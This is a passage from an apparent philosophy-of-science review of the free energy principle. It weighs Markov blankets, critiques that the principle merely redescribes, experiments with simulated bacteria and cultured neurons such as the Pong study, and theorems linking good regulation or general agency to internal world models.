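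They base this on *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If a photograph is equally likely to show each pendulum on the left or the right, and the two always swing together, each one's position gives one bit of information about the other's. But only someone looking at the photograph can use this information. Two accurate clocks in different houses share just as much information with no beam connecting them, and neither infers anything about the other.

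Kirchhoff and colleagues call what the pendulums do *mere active inference*. They warn against concluding that a system is autonomous because it has a blanket, and attribute autonomy only to systems capable of *adaptive active inference*. Such a system has a model of what its actions would lead to, and selects the action with the lowest expected free energy. An animal near a fast river, for example, has to predict the result of jumping in without trying it. A pendulum would qualify if it could leap from beam to beam, looking for one whose slight movements revealed another pendulum.

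The distinction counts against the agency reading, because by their account a pendulum models the other pendulum it is coupled to and is still not autonomous. Adaptive active inference is close to agency as defined here, since the animal selects an output for its predicted effects, but this selection requires a further ability that the Markov blanket does not provide.

Kirchhoff and colleagues add that the "ultimate endgame" of adaptive active inference is to become a pendulum, in a world so predictable that there is no longer any doubt about what to do. The animal is then aiming for a version of the dark room. They mention the sea squirt, which digests its own brain once it has settled in a suitable place. They suggest that humans have not reached this state because other people are hard to predict.

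### Particles that cannot act

Friston and colleagues draw finer distinctions. They use "particle" for anything with a blanket whose internal states encode beliefs in the sense just described, and sort particles as follows:

| Kind of particle | Defining feature |
|---|---|
| Inert | It has no active states |
| Active | It has at least one active state |
| Dissipative | Random fluctuations affect its path |
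| Conservative | Random fluctuations are negligible, as in large objects |
| Ordinary | Its active states influence its internal states directly |
| Strange | Its active states influence its internal states only through its senses |

The inert particles matter most for the agency reading. Friston and colleagues show that an inert particle's internal states obey the equations of a Bayesian filter, a generalised Kalman–Bucy filter. The free energy principle therefore covers things that track the outside world as well as the best filter could but cannot affect it. If such tracking counts as adequate modelling, the framework's own classification contradicts the agency reading.

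Friston and colleagues say that their definition rules out panpsychism, the view that mind is present in all matter. They argue that nobody can observe what happens behind a blanket, so an observer can detect inference only through active states. An inert particle has none, so an outsider could not tell whether it minimises free energy, any more than someone outside a black hole could inspect its interior. This argument limits what an observer can verify, but the mathematics still assigns beliefs to the stone's core. An engineer can also check whether a Kalman filter is estimating a position by reading the estimate from its memory, although Friston and colleagues might reply that this makes the memory part of the blanket.

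Friston and colleagues suggest that *strange* particles may be suitable for describing agents. A strange particle has no efference copy, meaning that its internal states have no direct access to its actions and must infer them from their effects on the senses, like any other hidden cause. Friston and colleagues write that this gives a particle "apparent autonomy or agency".

Missing information about one's own actions does not seem to be a mark of agency. An ordinary thermostat also detects that the heater is on only when the room warms up.

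The classification also makes it harder to separate animals from pendulums. Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguish them partly by saying that animals minimise expected free energy, but Friston and colleagues derive the same description for conservative particles with active states. A heavy pendulum is large enough for random fluctuations to be negligible, and Kirchhoff and colleagues had already credited pendulums with active states. If a pendulum meets the other conditions for being a particle, its swing also looks like it minimises expected free energy. So an animal must differ from a pendulum in how it produces its behaviour, by comparing the predicted results of several actions before carrying one out. Because the formula fits both, researchers would have to look for evidence of that comparison.

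### The redescription objection

Critics often complain that the free energy principle only redescribes what other sciences already explain. Part of the complaint is that the principle describes things that are not agents as making inferences. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, who defend the principle, accept in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) that researchers have applied it to pebbles and pendulums.

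The free energy principle also relabels control as inference, which the control-as-inference framework does openly. Kiverstein and colleagues also list the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, swing outwards as it speeds up, and partly close the steam valve. We could call the angle of the arms an estimate of the engine's speed and say that the valve makes a prediction about that speed come true, but this would not help an engineer predict the engine's behaviour. The vocabulary can still be useful. Baltieri and Buckley, for instance, derived a PID controller from free energy and interpreted its settings as precisions. Even if such an interpretation helps an engineer choose settings, it does not show that the finished device holds beliefs.

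Simulations in *As One and Many* illustrate how misleading a fitted model can be. A group of simulated agents plays a slot machine with three arms, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the others 20%. Between 4 and 100 internal agents each vote for an arm, and another agent pulls an arm with probability proportional to its votes. A modeller then treats the group as a single agent and estimates its *action precision*, or how consistently it chooses the option it considers best.

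The precision estimated for the group matches that of its members when they are identical, but falls sharply when their preferences differ. The fitted model then describes the group as one erratic individual, although its members disagree. *As One and Many* also notes that a group with no preferences would behave like one with very low precision, and that a group need not have a suitable model of its environment. A good fit to behaviour therefore does not establish whether the group has the model that the modeller has given it.

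Several philosophers have made the objection more precise. Mel Andrews argues that the principle is a mathematical structure that represents nothing in the world until scientists add an interpretation. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Baltieri and others, distinguishes two uses of the blanket. A *Pearl blanket*, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model, while a *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. The paper argues that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not by itself establish that Friston blankets exist.

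In their pendulum clock example, Kirchhoff and colleagues first treat the beam as the blanket, then treat the pendulums' positions as active states and their velocities as sensory states. Both choices may be useful, but the clocks do not determine which is correct.

Kiverstein and colleagues report similar criticisms from biology. Raja and colleagues observe that a cell makes its own membrane, but the definition of a Markov blanket does not require the internal states to produce it. Kathryn Nave argues that organisms constantly replace their material, so researchers must know how an organism is organised before they can locate its blanket.

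Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston replied in *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022) that the free energy principle does not mistake a scientist's model for part of the world. They see it as a model of systems that themselves look like modellers, so the scientist makes inferences about inferences. Friston and colleagues take a similar position in their paper on particles. They ask whether free energy minimisation explains a particle's internal dynamics or only describes them, and answer that one can say only that the particle "looks as if" it is inferring.

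This is a fair defence against the charge of confusing a model with the thing it models, but it also removes what the agency reading would need. An "as if" description can apply equally to a person planning a journey and a stone warming in the sun, so the description alone does not show that something is choosing what to do.

### When influence runs one way

Other critics have challenged the derivation itself. In 2021 Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed that papers had defined the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways. They also gave counterexamples to the original version of the result that internal states minimise free energy.

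Aguilera and colleagues, whose argument Kiverstein and colleagues summarise, studied simple systems governed by linear equations with random noise. They reasoned that if the principle's assumptions fail in these systems, they are unlikely to hold in more complicated ones. They found that the principle needs a Markov blanket and that the blanket must rule out *solenoidal coupling* between inside and outside. Solenoidal flow circulates through a system's states without leading to more probable ones, like a marble rolling round the inside of a bowl at a constant height. Aguilera and colleagues argue that systems meeting both conditions can interact with their surroundings only in symmetrical ways.

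The stone example shows why symmetry matters. Suppose, as before, that the air influences the surface and the surface influences the core, but nothing flows back. Suppose also that the surface is now at 20 degrees. If the core is warmer, the surface has probably been warmer too and is cooling, so the air is probably colder than we would otherwise expect. We can therefore learn something about the air from the core's temperature that we can't learn from the surface's present temperature, so the surface is not a Markov blanket.

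In a linear model where the air, surface and core all respond at the same rate, and the surface and core each receive a tenth as much noise as the air, the correlation between core and air at a given surface temperature is about −0.29 instead of zero. If each influence is matched by an equal one in the opposite direction, and the noise is the same everywhere, the correlation is exactly zero and the blanket is perfect. But then the core influences the surface, so the surface no longer fits the definition of a sensory state.

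The later, path-based formulation avoids this difficulty by considering whole histories instead of single moments. Someone who knows the surface's entire history learns nothing more about the air from the core, even when influence runs only one way. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) states the general result without assuming that the system is in a steady state. For any history of sensory states, the most likely history of the internal and active states is a minimum or other stationary point of free energy.

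Friston and colleagues still assume smooth, normally distributed noise that does not depend on the system's state, and laws of motion that stay constant over the short period they consider. They also need different blanket histories to produce different internal histories. For nonlinear systems, they note that many mappings between histories have this property, which is a reason to expect it in a given system but not a proof. To include active states in the result, they also require that external histories add nothing to what sensory histories reveal about the particle's behaviour.

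The path-based version is an improvement because it covers one-way influences like those between an animal's senses and its brain. But it sets fewer conditions, so even more things that nobody regards as agents will qualify, which makes the first part of the redescription objection harder to answer.

### The charge from enactivism

Enactivists hold that minds arise from the way living things maintain themselves. Their sense of "agent" is more demanding than the one used here, because an agent must regulate its exchanges with its environment according to its own needs. A bacterium that swims towards food changes its relation to its surroundings in a way that the surroundings do not. Enactivists call this *interactional asymmetry*, and Aguilera and colleagues' result suggests that the free energy principle cannot represent it.

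Kiverstein and colleagues, who want to combine the two approaches, answer that since scientific models idealise, critics commit a "literalist fallacy" when they expect an organism to have every property of the model. An organism might temporarily violate the model's assumptions but still satisfy them on average over time, and these violations could let it change how it interacts with the world.

The reply is reasonable in general, but it depends on what the idealisation leaves out. A physicist can ignore friction when calculating how long a stone takes to fall down a well, but not when explaining why a sliding block stops. If interactional asymmetry is part of what makes something an agent, a model that is accurate only when the asymmetry averages out does not explain agency. The path-based formulation is a better answer because it does not require symmetrical influences.

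Di Paolo and colleagues also object that a system which keeps returning to the same steady state eventually stops being affected by its past, whereas embryonic development, metamorphosis and learning skills change the possibilities open to an organism. Kiverstein and colleagues respond that an agent which balances exploration against its existing goals would be *metastable*, meaning that it moves between patterns of activity without settling permanently into any. Its past would then affect what it does next.

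The path-based version also helps here because it does not assume a steady state. It does assume that the laws of motion stay constant throughout the analysis. That may be acceptable for a caterpillar eating a leaf, but it is less so for one turning into a butterfly, because the laws that describe its behaviour are changing.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston accept an "as if" description, but Kiverstein and colleagues want active inference models to represent a real property of agents, which they call *sensorimotor autonomy*. A system has it when its habits sustain themselves and give it goals, as when a person comes to need her morning coffee. They present this as a proposal and leave the formal models for future work. They also acknowledge that in most active inference models so far, the simulated agent selects from a fixed set of possible policies that the modeller specifies in advance.

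## Experiments with and without an action loop, 2020 to 2023

An "as if" description that fits a stone as well as a traveller cannot show what acting adds to a model. An experiment might, if it compares a system that acts with a similar one that does not. The cleanest comparison uses a *yoked control*, a learner that receives exactly the same observations as an acting learner but cannot influence them. If the yoked learner learns just as much, acting helps only by producing useful data. If it learns less, control over the data must also help.

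In *Neural representation in active inference*, Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023) simulate a finger that behaves much like the heated room. With action, the finger reaches the preferred angle. Without action, the estimate settles halfway between the real and preferred angles. The two runs also produce different sensory signals, so switching off action does not separate the effect of acting from the effect of the signals. An estimator that received a recording of the moving finger's signals would calculate the same angles without controlling anything.

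The experimenter also has to decide whether the yoked learner gets a record of the actions. Suppose a bacterium is heading towards food. If it swims straight, it will almost always still be heading towards food a moment later. If it turns at random, it will be only about half the time. If the two actions were equally common, a yoked learner without a record of them would estimate the chance of still heading towards food at about 75%, which is wrong for both actions.

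A yoked computer program that has a complete record and starts with the same model as the learner that acted will reach the same beliefs, as in the example of the unknown heater. This may not be true of living neurons, because their connections may change differently when their input depends on their own firing. A yoked control would therefore be most informative in living tissue. Three studies published between 2020 and 2023, one of a simulated bacterium and two of cultured neurons, are relevant to what acting adds, but none used a yoked control.

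### Four ways for a bacterium to learn

In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Alexander Tschantz, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley simulated a simple version of the bacterium *E. coli* looking for the source of a chemical. The bacterium senses only whether it is facing up or down the chemical gradient. It can "run" one unit forward or "tumble" into a random new direction, and it has to learn how each action affects what it senses next.

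The researchers compared four rules for choosing actions during learning. Agents acted at random, sought information about their own models, sought the observations they preferred (facing up the gradient), or combined the last two aims by minimising expected free energy. The researchers then placed each agent 400 units from the source and gave it 1,000 steps to approach, with no further learning. Every agent used expected free energy to choose its actions in this test, so any differences would come from the learned models.

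| Rule during learning | Accuracy of the learned model | Agents that failed the task after 4,000 learning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Highest (tied) | None |
| Information only | Highest (tied) | None |
| Expected free energy | Intermediate | None |
| Preferred observations only | Lowest | 36% |

Accuracy here means how close an agent's model is to the one it would learn from unlimited data on every action. An agent failed if it moved less than 50 units towards the source.

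The success of the random rule counts against the agency reading. The system that acted at random did not choose its outputs for their predicted effects, so it was not an agent in the sense used here, but it still learned one of the two most accurate models. That model could then guide an agent to the source once the researchers supplied a different rule for action. This also counts against the one-mechanism reading, as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's interchangeable planners did. Random choice probably did well because the bacterium had few situations to explore. In a larger simulated world, information-seeking agents learned considerably more accurate models than random ones.

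Agents that minimised expected free energy learned the task in the fewest steps, although their models were less accurate. They spent most of their time running up the gradient and learned most about that. When the researchers reversed the preferences, the agents learned more about running down it. The researchers conclude that such models support adaptive behaviour "because of" their inaccuracy, but the results support only the narrower claim that learning just what a task requires saves time. The more accurate models also led agents to the source, but took longer to learn. The test may also have favoured the agents that minimised expected free energy, because only they had trained with the rule that all the agents used in the test.

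#### When acting makes a model worse

The agents that sought only preferred observations show how acting can damage learning. A tumble leaves the bacterium facing up the gradient about half the time. If an agent starts with the false belief that running works less often than this, it will tumble instead of running and never discover its mistake. The researchers call this a *bad bootstrap*. They found this false belief in a failed model they picked at random, and extending the learning period to 10,000 steps did not help.

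An agent that chooses actions by expected free energy can recover from a faulty model. In one simulation, such an agent tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had little left to learn about tumbling. The information it could gain by running then made running the better choice, so it tried running, found that it worked and kept doing it.

A yoked control would show why the agents failed. If a failed agent had received a random agent's record of actions and observations, then using the same learning rule, it would have learned that running works, so its problem was the data it had chosen. The study does not test this explanation directly, however, because all four groups obtained their data by acting.

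The researchers also compared what they call active and passive accuracy, but neither measure involves a yoked learner. After 300 steps of learning, agents predicted the results of their own chosen actions in the active condition and of random actions in the passive one. Agents that sought only preferred observations made the smallest errors about their own actions, even though their models were the least accurate overall. This is partly because they tended to repeat familiar actions, whose results were easier to predict.

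### Neurons that cannot change their input

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, studied cultures of neurons from the brains of rat embryos. The cultures grew over a grid of 64 electrodes, 32 of which delivered electrical pulses. Two hidden sources, each randomly on or off, determined the pulses. Half of the stimulating electrodes followed source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 with a probability of 25%, and the other half did the reverse. A culture had to separate the two sources, much as a listener picks out two voices in a noisy room.

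Each session delivered one pattern of pulses per second for 256 seconds, followed by a rest. The researchers fixed the sequence in advance and repeated it for 100 sessions over about 14 hours. The culture's firing therefore had no effect on its input, which makes this a case of passive inference in living tissue.

Over the sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2. The control condition consisted of 30 experiments on 21 cultures. On average, about 17 electrodes per experiment recorded a preference for source 1, 15 for source 2 and 12 for neither. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing connections between neurons partly prevented the learning, which suggests that the learning depended on such changes.

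#### Predicting ninety sessions from ten

To predict how a culture would change, Isomura and colleagues started from an equation in which two groups of neurons each respond to a weighted sum of the 32 inputs. They had shown earlier that the function this equation minimises has the same form as variational free energy for a model with two hidden sources. The neurons' activity corresponds to beliefs about the sources, their connection strengths to beliefs about how the sources produce the pulses, and their firing thresholds to the prior.

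The same function gives a rule for learning. The strength of an electrode's connection to the group, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, moves towards the share of the group's activity that coincides with a pulse at that electrode. For neurons that detected source 1 perfectly, this share would be 0.875 at the electrodes that mostly follow source 1 and 0.625 at the others. The connection strengths would come to reflect how the sources were mixed.

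The researchers estimated the thresholds and initial strengths from the first 10 sessions, then ran the equations forward to session 100. They report an error of less than 4% in the connection strengths and correct predictions of more than 80% of the neuronal responses in the last session. Free energy, calculated from the recorded responses, fell during training, and fell faster when the sources were easier to separate.

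These figures are less impressive than they sound. The researchers calculated both the "observed" and the predicted connection strengths with the same formula and stimuli, using recorded responses for one and predicted responses for the other, rather than measuring the connections directly. The 4% error should also be compared with a baseline. If neurons detected the sources perfectly, a prediction of no learning, with every rescaled strength at 0.5, would be off by about 24% on the same measure. If the strengths had moved only 40% as far from 0.5 as in that case, the same prediction would be off by only about 5%.

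The later sessions also influenced the prediction indirectly. Although the equations used only early data, the researchers grouped electrodes by their average preference over all 100 sessions, then predicted each group's average response. Most of the control recordings came from an earlier study, so for those cultures the researchers were predicting results that already existed.

That earlier study, *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, attributed the learning to a modified form of *Hebbian plasticity*, in which connections strengthen when the neurons they join are active together. The 2023 rule is also Hebbian, with an extra term that keeps activity in balance. A neuroscientist could simulate it without mentioning free energy. Isomura and colleagues respond that free energy is needed to find the right balance between the two terms. They accept that the free energy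 principle can arguably describe any biological data, so they tested predictions instead of only fitting a model.

Their drug experiments test the claim about thresholds. In simulations, a network learned to separate the sources when its prior probability of a source being on was 0.5, the true value, but learned poorly when the prior was 0.2 or 0.8. Drugs that made the cultures less or more excitable also weakened their learning. This fits the idea that excitability encodes a prior, but many other theories would also predict that a network learns badly when its neurons fire too little or too much.

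*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, calls the study "the most direct evidence yet" in work on Bayesian inference by cultured neurons. However the learning is best explained, the neurons learned to tell hidden causes apart using data they neither selected nor influenced. If a model of two sources counts as adequate, this is a counterexample to the data reading. It also counts against the agency reading, because the cultures could not affect their surroundings. The model is very small, though, and the study cannot show whether control would have improved it, because it had no group of cultures that could control the pulses.

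### Neurons that move a paddle

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, gave their cultures that kind of control. They connected human and mouse neurons to a simulation of *Pong*, an arcade game in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the pulses became more frequent as the ball approached the paddle's side. Activity in some areas of the culture moved the paddle up, while activity in others moved it down.

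The researchers reasoned that if neurons minimise free energy, they should learn to avoid unpredictable input. They therefore followed each hit with a brief, regular burst of pulses on all eight electrodes, and each miss with four seconds of pulses at random places and times. After the random pulses and a pause, the ball restarted in a random direction.

The main experiment compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the rest. In 239 sessions with 20 cultures, the average number of hits before a miss increased. It did not increase in chips without cells, in simulations where random noise moved the paddle, or in cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation. The human cultures initially did worse than the chips without cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start. Both human and mouse cultures still finished ahead of all the controls. The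 learning did not clearly carry over from one day to the next.

None of these controls consisted of neurons that received the game's stimulation without influencing it. Kagan and colleagues came closer in a further experiment with three conditions:

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Improvement during a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Regular burst | Random pulses, pause, random restart | Yes |
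| Silent | No burst | Silence, random restart | Not significant |
| No feedback | No burst | Ball bounces and play continues | Not significant |

Later in the sessions, the Stimulus cultures did best, and the Silent cultures did better than those without feedback. Kagan and colleagues conclude that learning needs a closed loop, in which a culture's activity affects its input, and that information about the ball is not enough.

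The No-feedback condition removed the bursts, random pulses and pauses as well as their connection to the culture's behaviour, so it is not a yoked control. Any of the three could have changed how the neurons fired. The loop may also have stayed partly closed, because part of the methods section describes the stimulation as encoding the ball's position *relative to the paddle*. If that also applied in the No-feedback condition, moving the paddle would still have changed the input.

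In a yoked version, researchers would record all the pulses that one culture received during a game and deliver them to a second culture. The second culture's activity could move an invisible paddle, which the researchers would score against the recorded ball, but the paddle's movements would not affect the pulses. If only the first culture improved, its improvement would have to depend on control over the input. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation differed statistically between their conditions, and they suggest stimulation "decoupled from the environment" for future research.

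#### Surprise or reinforcement?

Even a successful yoked experiment would not show that the neurons were minimising free energy. Kagan and colleagues mention that regular stimulation might stabilise the connections active before a hit, while random stimulation might disrupt those active before a miss. The NESS (2022), a blog, similarly argues that the predictable pulses reinforced random firing that happened to be in the right direction. Under this explanation, the culture needs a closed loop but no model of the game.

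Besides predictability, the two kinds of feedback also differed in frequency, voltage and duration. The regular burst delivered 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. The random pulses came at five per second for four seconds, at twice the voltage. A better test of the free energy explanation would change only whether the pattern was regular or random.

The Silent condition raises a problem similar to the dark-room problem. The silence after a miss is easy to predict, so a culture that minimised surprise might be expected to miss the ball. Kagan and colleagues reply that the ball restarts randomly, which makes what follows a miss less predictable overall than continued play. Their explanation also fits the No-feedback condition, where the ball's path stays predictable whether or not the paddle hits it, so a hit would not reduce surprise.

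Their measurements of neural activity fit less well. They used the entropy of the neurons' responses, a measure of how varied those responses were, as a stand-in for average surprise. Entropy rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted, but it rose even higher after silence, which produced less learning. If the cultures were learning to avoid states of high entropy, silence should have been at least as effective as the pulses. Kagan and colleagues say that entropy inside a culture need not match the unpredictability of its input, and describe these results as supportive but not conclusive. That is reasonable, but it means the entropy measurements cannot establish that the cultures were minimising surprise about their input.

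The Pong study therefore provides some evidence that feedback from action changes how neurons behave. It provides little evidence about the data reading, because the researchers measured success at the game, not the accuracy of any model. It also does not establish agency in the sense used here, because a culture could improve without predicting the effects of its firing if hits strengthen whatever firing came before them.

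### The dispute over "sentience"

In published reactions, the study's title drew more criticism than its controls. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Many readers understand the word to mean the capacity for conscious experience, or specifically for feelings such as pleasure and pain. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the word because of this ambiguity and cites the Pong study as an example of the weaker sense.

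In March 2023, *Neuron*, which had published the study, printed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a critical letter by 30 scientists. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) wrote that the article had led to positive media coverage but also to a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". A commentator quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) had earlier called the research "super cool", but described the neurons' activity as simple circuit responses.

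The Pong team replied that they agreed accurate communication was important and had taken care not to oversell their work. They argued for clearly defined terms and invited other scientists to help develop a standard vocabulary.

A shared vocabulary would help, but the team's definition would not distinguish systems that act from systems that do not. Isomura and colleagues' cultures controlled nothing, but they also responded and adapted to stimulation, so they would arguably count as sentient under it.

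Work with the Pong system continued in 2025 with *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, which compares human and mouse cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which artificial neural networks learn from rewards. The comparison can help show how much practice each kind of learner needs. To find out whether the cultures need control over their input, researchers would still have to compare them with cultures that receive the same pulses without that control.

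## Theorems that link acting well to having a model, 1970 to 2025

The agency reading is a claim about every possible system, so a theorem might establish it, but experiments on particular cells could not. Since 1970, researchers have proved several results that people summarise as "a system that acts well must have a model". These results differ in their assumptions and their definitions of "model". The direction of the implication also matters, because the agency reading requires that having a model implies being an agent.

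### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that responds to events in a system. The event and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call the regulator successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they vary as little as possible.

Suppose nights are either cold or mild, and a heater has a high and a low setting. High on a cold night and low on a mild night both bring the room to 20 degrees, while the other two combinations give 28 or 12. The best regulator uses high on cold nights and low on mild ones, so its response r is a function of the event s:

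r = h(s)

Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this function h. Their theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always has such a function.

The proof is short. If a regulator sometimes chose high and sometimes low on cold nights, with different results, it would not be optimal, because it could make its outcomes vary less by favouring whichever result was already more common overall. If two settings give the same result, the regulator can drop one of them. A regulator that keeps choosing between them at random does equally well but has no function h. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators are not models, and describe them as unnecessarily complex.

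The function can also be constant. In a well-insulated house where the low setting gives 20 degrees every night, a heater stuck on low is a "model" of the weather, although nothing in it changes with the weather. If the heater brought the room to 35 degrees every night, the entropy of the outcome would still be zero, so low entropy does not require good outcomes. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematical paper its author has seen. Successful regulation implies a model, but the model may contain no information about the system.

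### The internal model principle

Control theorists have proved results that give the model a larger role. In the 1970s, Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version of the internal model principle, which applies to linear systems. *The internal model principle*, a plain explanation of a more abstract version, gives the usual slogan that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment, but adds that "every word needs a footnote".

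The idea is easiest to see when regulation is perfect. Suppose cold and mild days alternate, and a heater must supply three units of heat on cold days and one on mild days to keep a room at exactly 20 degrees. Once it succeeds, the thermometer reads 20 every day, so the reading no longer shows whether the day is cold or mild. The heater must therefore contain something that alternates in step with the weather.

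Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four assumptions behind one general version. Applied to the heater, they are:

1. The weather affects the room, and nothing affects the weather. The heater observes the room fully.
2. From any starting point, the room eventually reaches its target and stays there.
3. Once the room is on target, the heater's state changes without using the thermometer.
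4. Each state of the weather then goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

The heater therefore models the weather, in the sense that a map from weather states to heater states preserves how they change over time. Advancing the weather by a day and then applying the map gives the same heater state as applying the map first and then advancing the heater by a day.

Baltieri and colleagues consider the third and fourth assumptions strong. Noise can violate the third, because a controller that keeps a room's temperature within a range despite noise has to keep reacting to its thermometer. They find the fourth hard to motivate in practice. They also show that one can read the resulting model as a special case of Bayesian filtering in which the updated belief does not depend on observations. In this ideal case the controller acts without learning anything from its senses, so it is odd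 to cite the result as support for the claim that perception and action cannot be separated.

The model can also be very simple. If the disturbance is constant, the model only has to hold a number. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) writes such a model as dθ/dt = 0 and notes that it can generate any constant signal. The integral term that cancelled the steady force on the sliding block was a model of this kind. It would cancel a steady wind or the pull of a slope equally well, and it does not distinguish between them.

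Good regulation alone does not imply that a system contains a model of the signals it receives. *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* points out that a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly without one. A proof that regulation requires a model has to exclude such systems. Francis and Wonham did so by requiring regulation to survive small changes in the system, while *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* requires the output to respond to sudden changes in the input. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* adds that the second requirement suits biology, where organisms often need to detect a change before they return to normal. In cruise control, by contrast, a designer would prefer that a hill cause no noticeable change in speed.

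### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, avoid these assumptions by redefining what it means to have a model. Under their minimal definition of regulation, an observer picks a *good set* of states, and a system is a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it and its environment stay in that set forever. Their result covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

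A heater might warm a room by one degree per step when it is on and let it cool by one degree per step when it is off. It switches on at 19 degrees or below, switches off at 21 or above, and otherwise stays as it is. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, the temperature goes to 20, 21, 20, 19 and then repeats, which meets the goal of staying between 18 and 22.

In this cycle the heater is on only at 19 or 20 and off only at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as a belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who believed the room was at 19 or 20 and knew the heater was on would expect 20 or 21 next. A reading of 21 would then rule out 20. The heater switches off at 21, and its new "belief" that the room is at 20 or 21 is less precise than the person's but still correct.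 Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget in this way.

The theorem is that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The direction from beliefs to good regulation assumes more than a model, because it starts from a system whose beliefs *and actions* already guarantee its goal.

The heater's beliefs depend on the observer's choices. If the observer considers every starting point from which the room stays between 18 and 22, instead of only the cycle above, "on" means anything from 18 to 21 and "off" anything from 19 to 22. These beliefs are vaguer, although the heater has not changed. Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, which is close to the redescription objection. They add that the choice is not arbitrary, because the system's behaviour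 must contain the patterns that make the interpretation possible.

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so its assigned belief never changes. They accept that this interpretation may not be worth taking seriously, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs would change in complicated ways as clues came in. Their approach is a sensible way to explain how simple devices can regulate without any obvious model. But because the theorem applies even to a doorstop, it cannot show that having a model is a mark of agency. The work arose partly from an attempt to remove approximations from a version of the free energy principle, though they don't know whether the theorem and the principle are related in any precise way.

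### Models that competence requires

Two results from Google DeepMind concern models with much more content. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies systems that make good decisions even after something changes their environment. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment. She knows about the treatment but cannot experiment, so to judge the patients' risks she has to know how it affects their diseases and symptoms.

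Richens and Everitt assume that the system is told what has changed and decides nearly as well as possible after every change in a large class. These changes include fixing any variable at a chosen value, and random mixtures of such changes. They prove that, for almost all decision tasks, someone could then work out an approximate *causal model* from the system's decisions. A causal model is a diagram of which variables affect which, together with the probabilities. The model covers every variable that influences how well a decision turns out, and it becomes exact as the decisions become optimal.

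The proof uses the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose a system has to guess whether a heater is on, and the heater is on with probability 0.8. Someone then forces it off with probability q. The best guess changes from "on" to "off" when 0.8 × (1 − q) falls to 0.5, which happens at q = 0.375. An observer who sees the guess switch at 0.375 can therefore calculate the original probability of 0.8.

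For simplicity, Richens and Everitt assume that an agent's decision does not affect its environment, so a program that labels images counts as an agent in their theorem. They expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment. As it stands, the theorem links having a model to robust good judgement, whether or not the system is an agent in the sense used here.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do consider systems that change their environment. Their agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It can observe everything relevant, and the environment has finitely many states, any of which can be reached from any other. A goal may involve up to n sub-goals in sequence, and for every such goal the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The *world model*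 is the set of probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate each of these from the agent's choices, with an error no larger than

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.8 and the agent does half as well as possible on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.08. With only two sub-goals the limit is 0.8, which is almost useless.

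Their method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose a heater lights with probability 0.8 each time someone presses a button. The agent must press it ten times and choose whether to aim for the heater lighting at most r times or more than r times. An optimal agent chooses "more than r" for every r up to 7 and "at most r" from 8 onwards. The switch at 8 implies that the probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84, and a longer series of presses would narrow this range.

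Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step can act optimally without a world model in their sense. They say it can be enough for the agent to know which action is best, without knowing how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues present the theorem as support for frameworks such as active inference, which assume that agents have world models. The theorem supports that assumption for agents that can pursue many long-term goals on request, but it gives less support for bacteria, which pursue few goals, and none for stones. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The title of a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that cannot observe everything.

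Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the data reading. They trained agents on records of random actions in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, so the agents' own goals played no part in selecting the data. The agents learned to pursue long sequences of goals, and the researchers recovered an accurate model of the environment from the agents' choices.

### A filter that tracks a satellite

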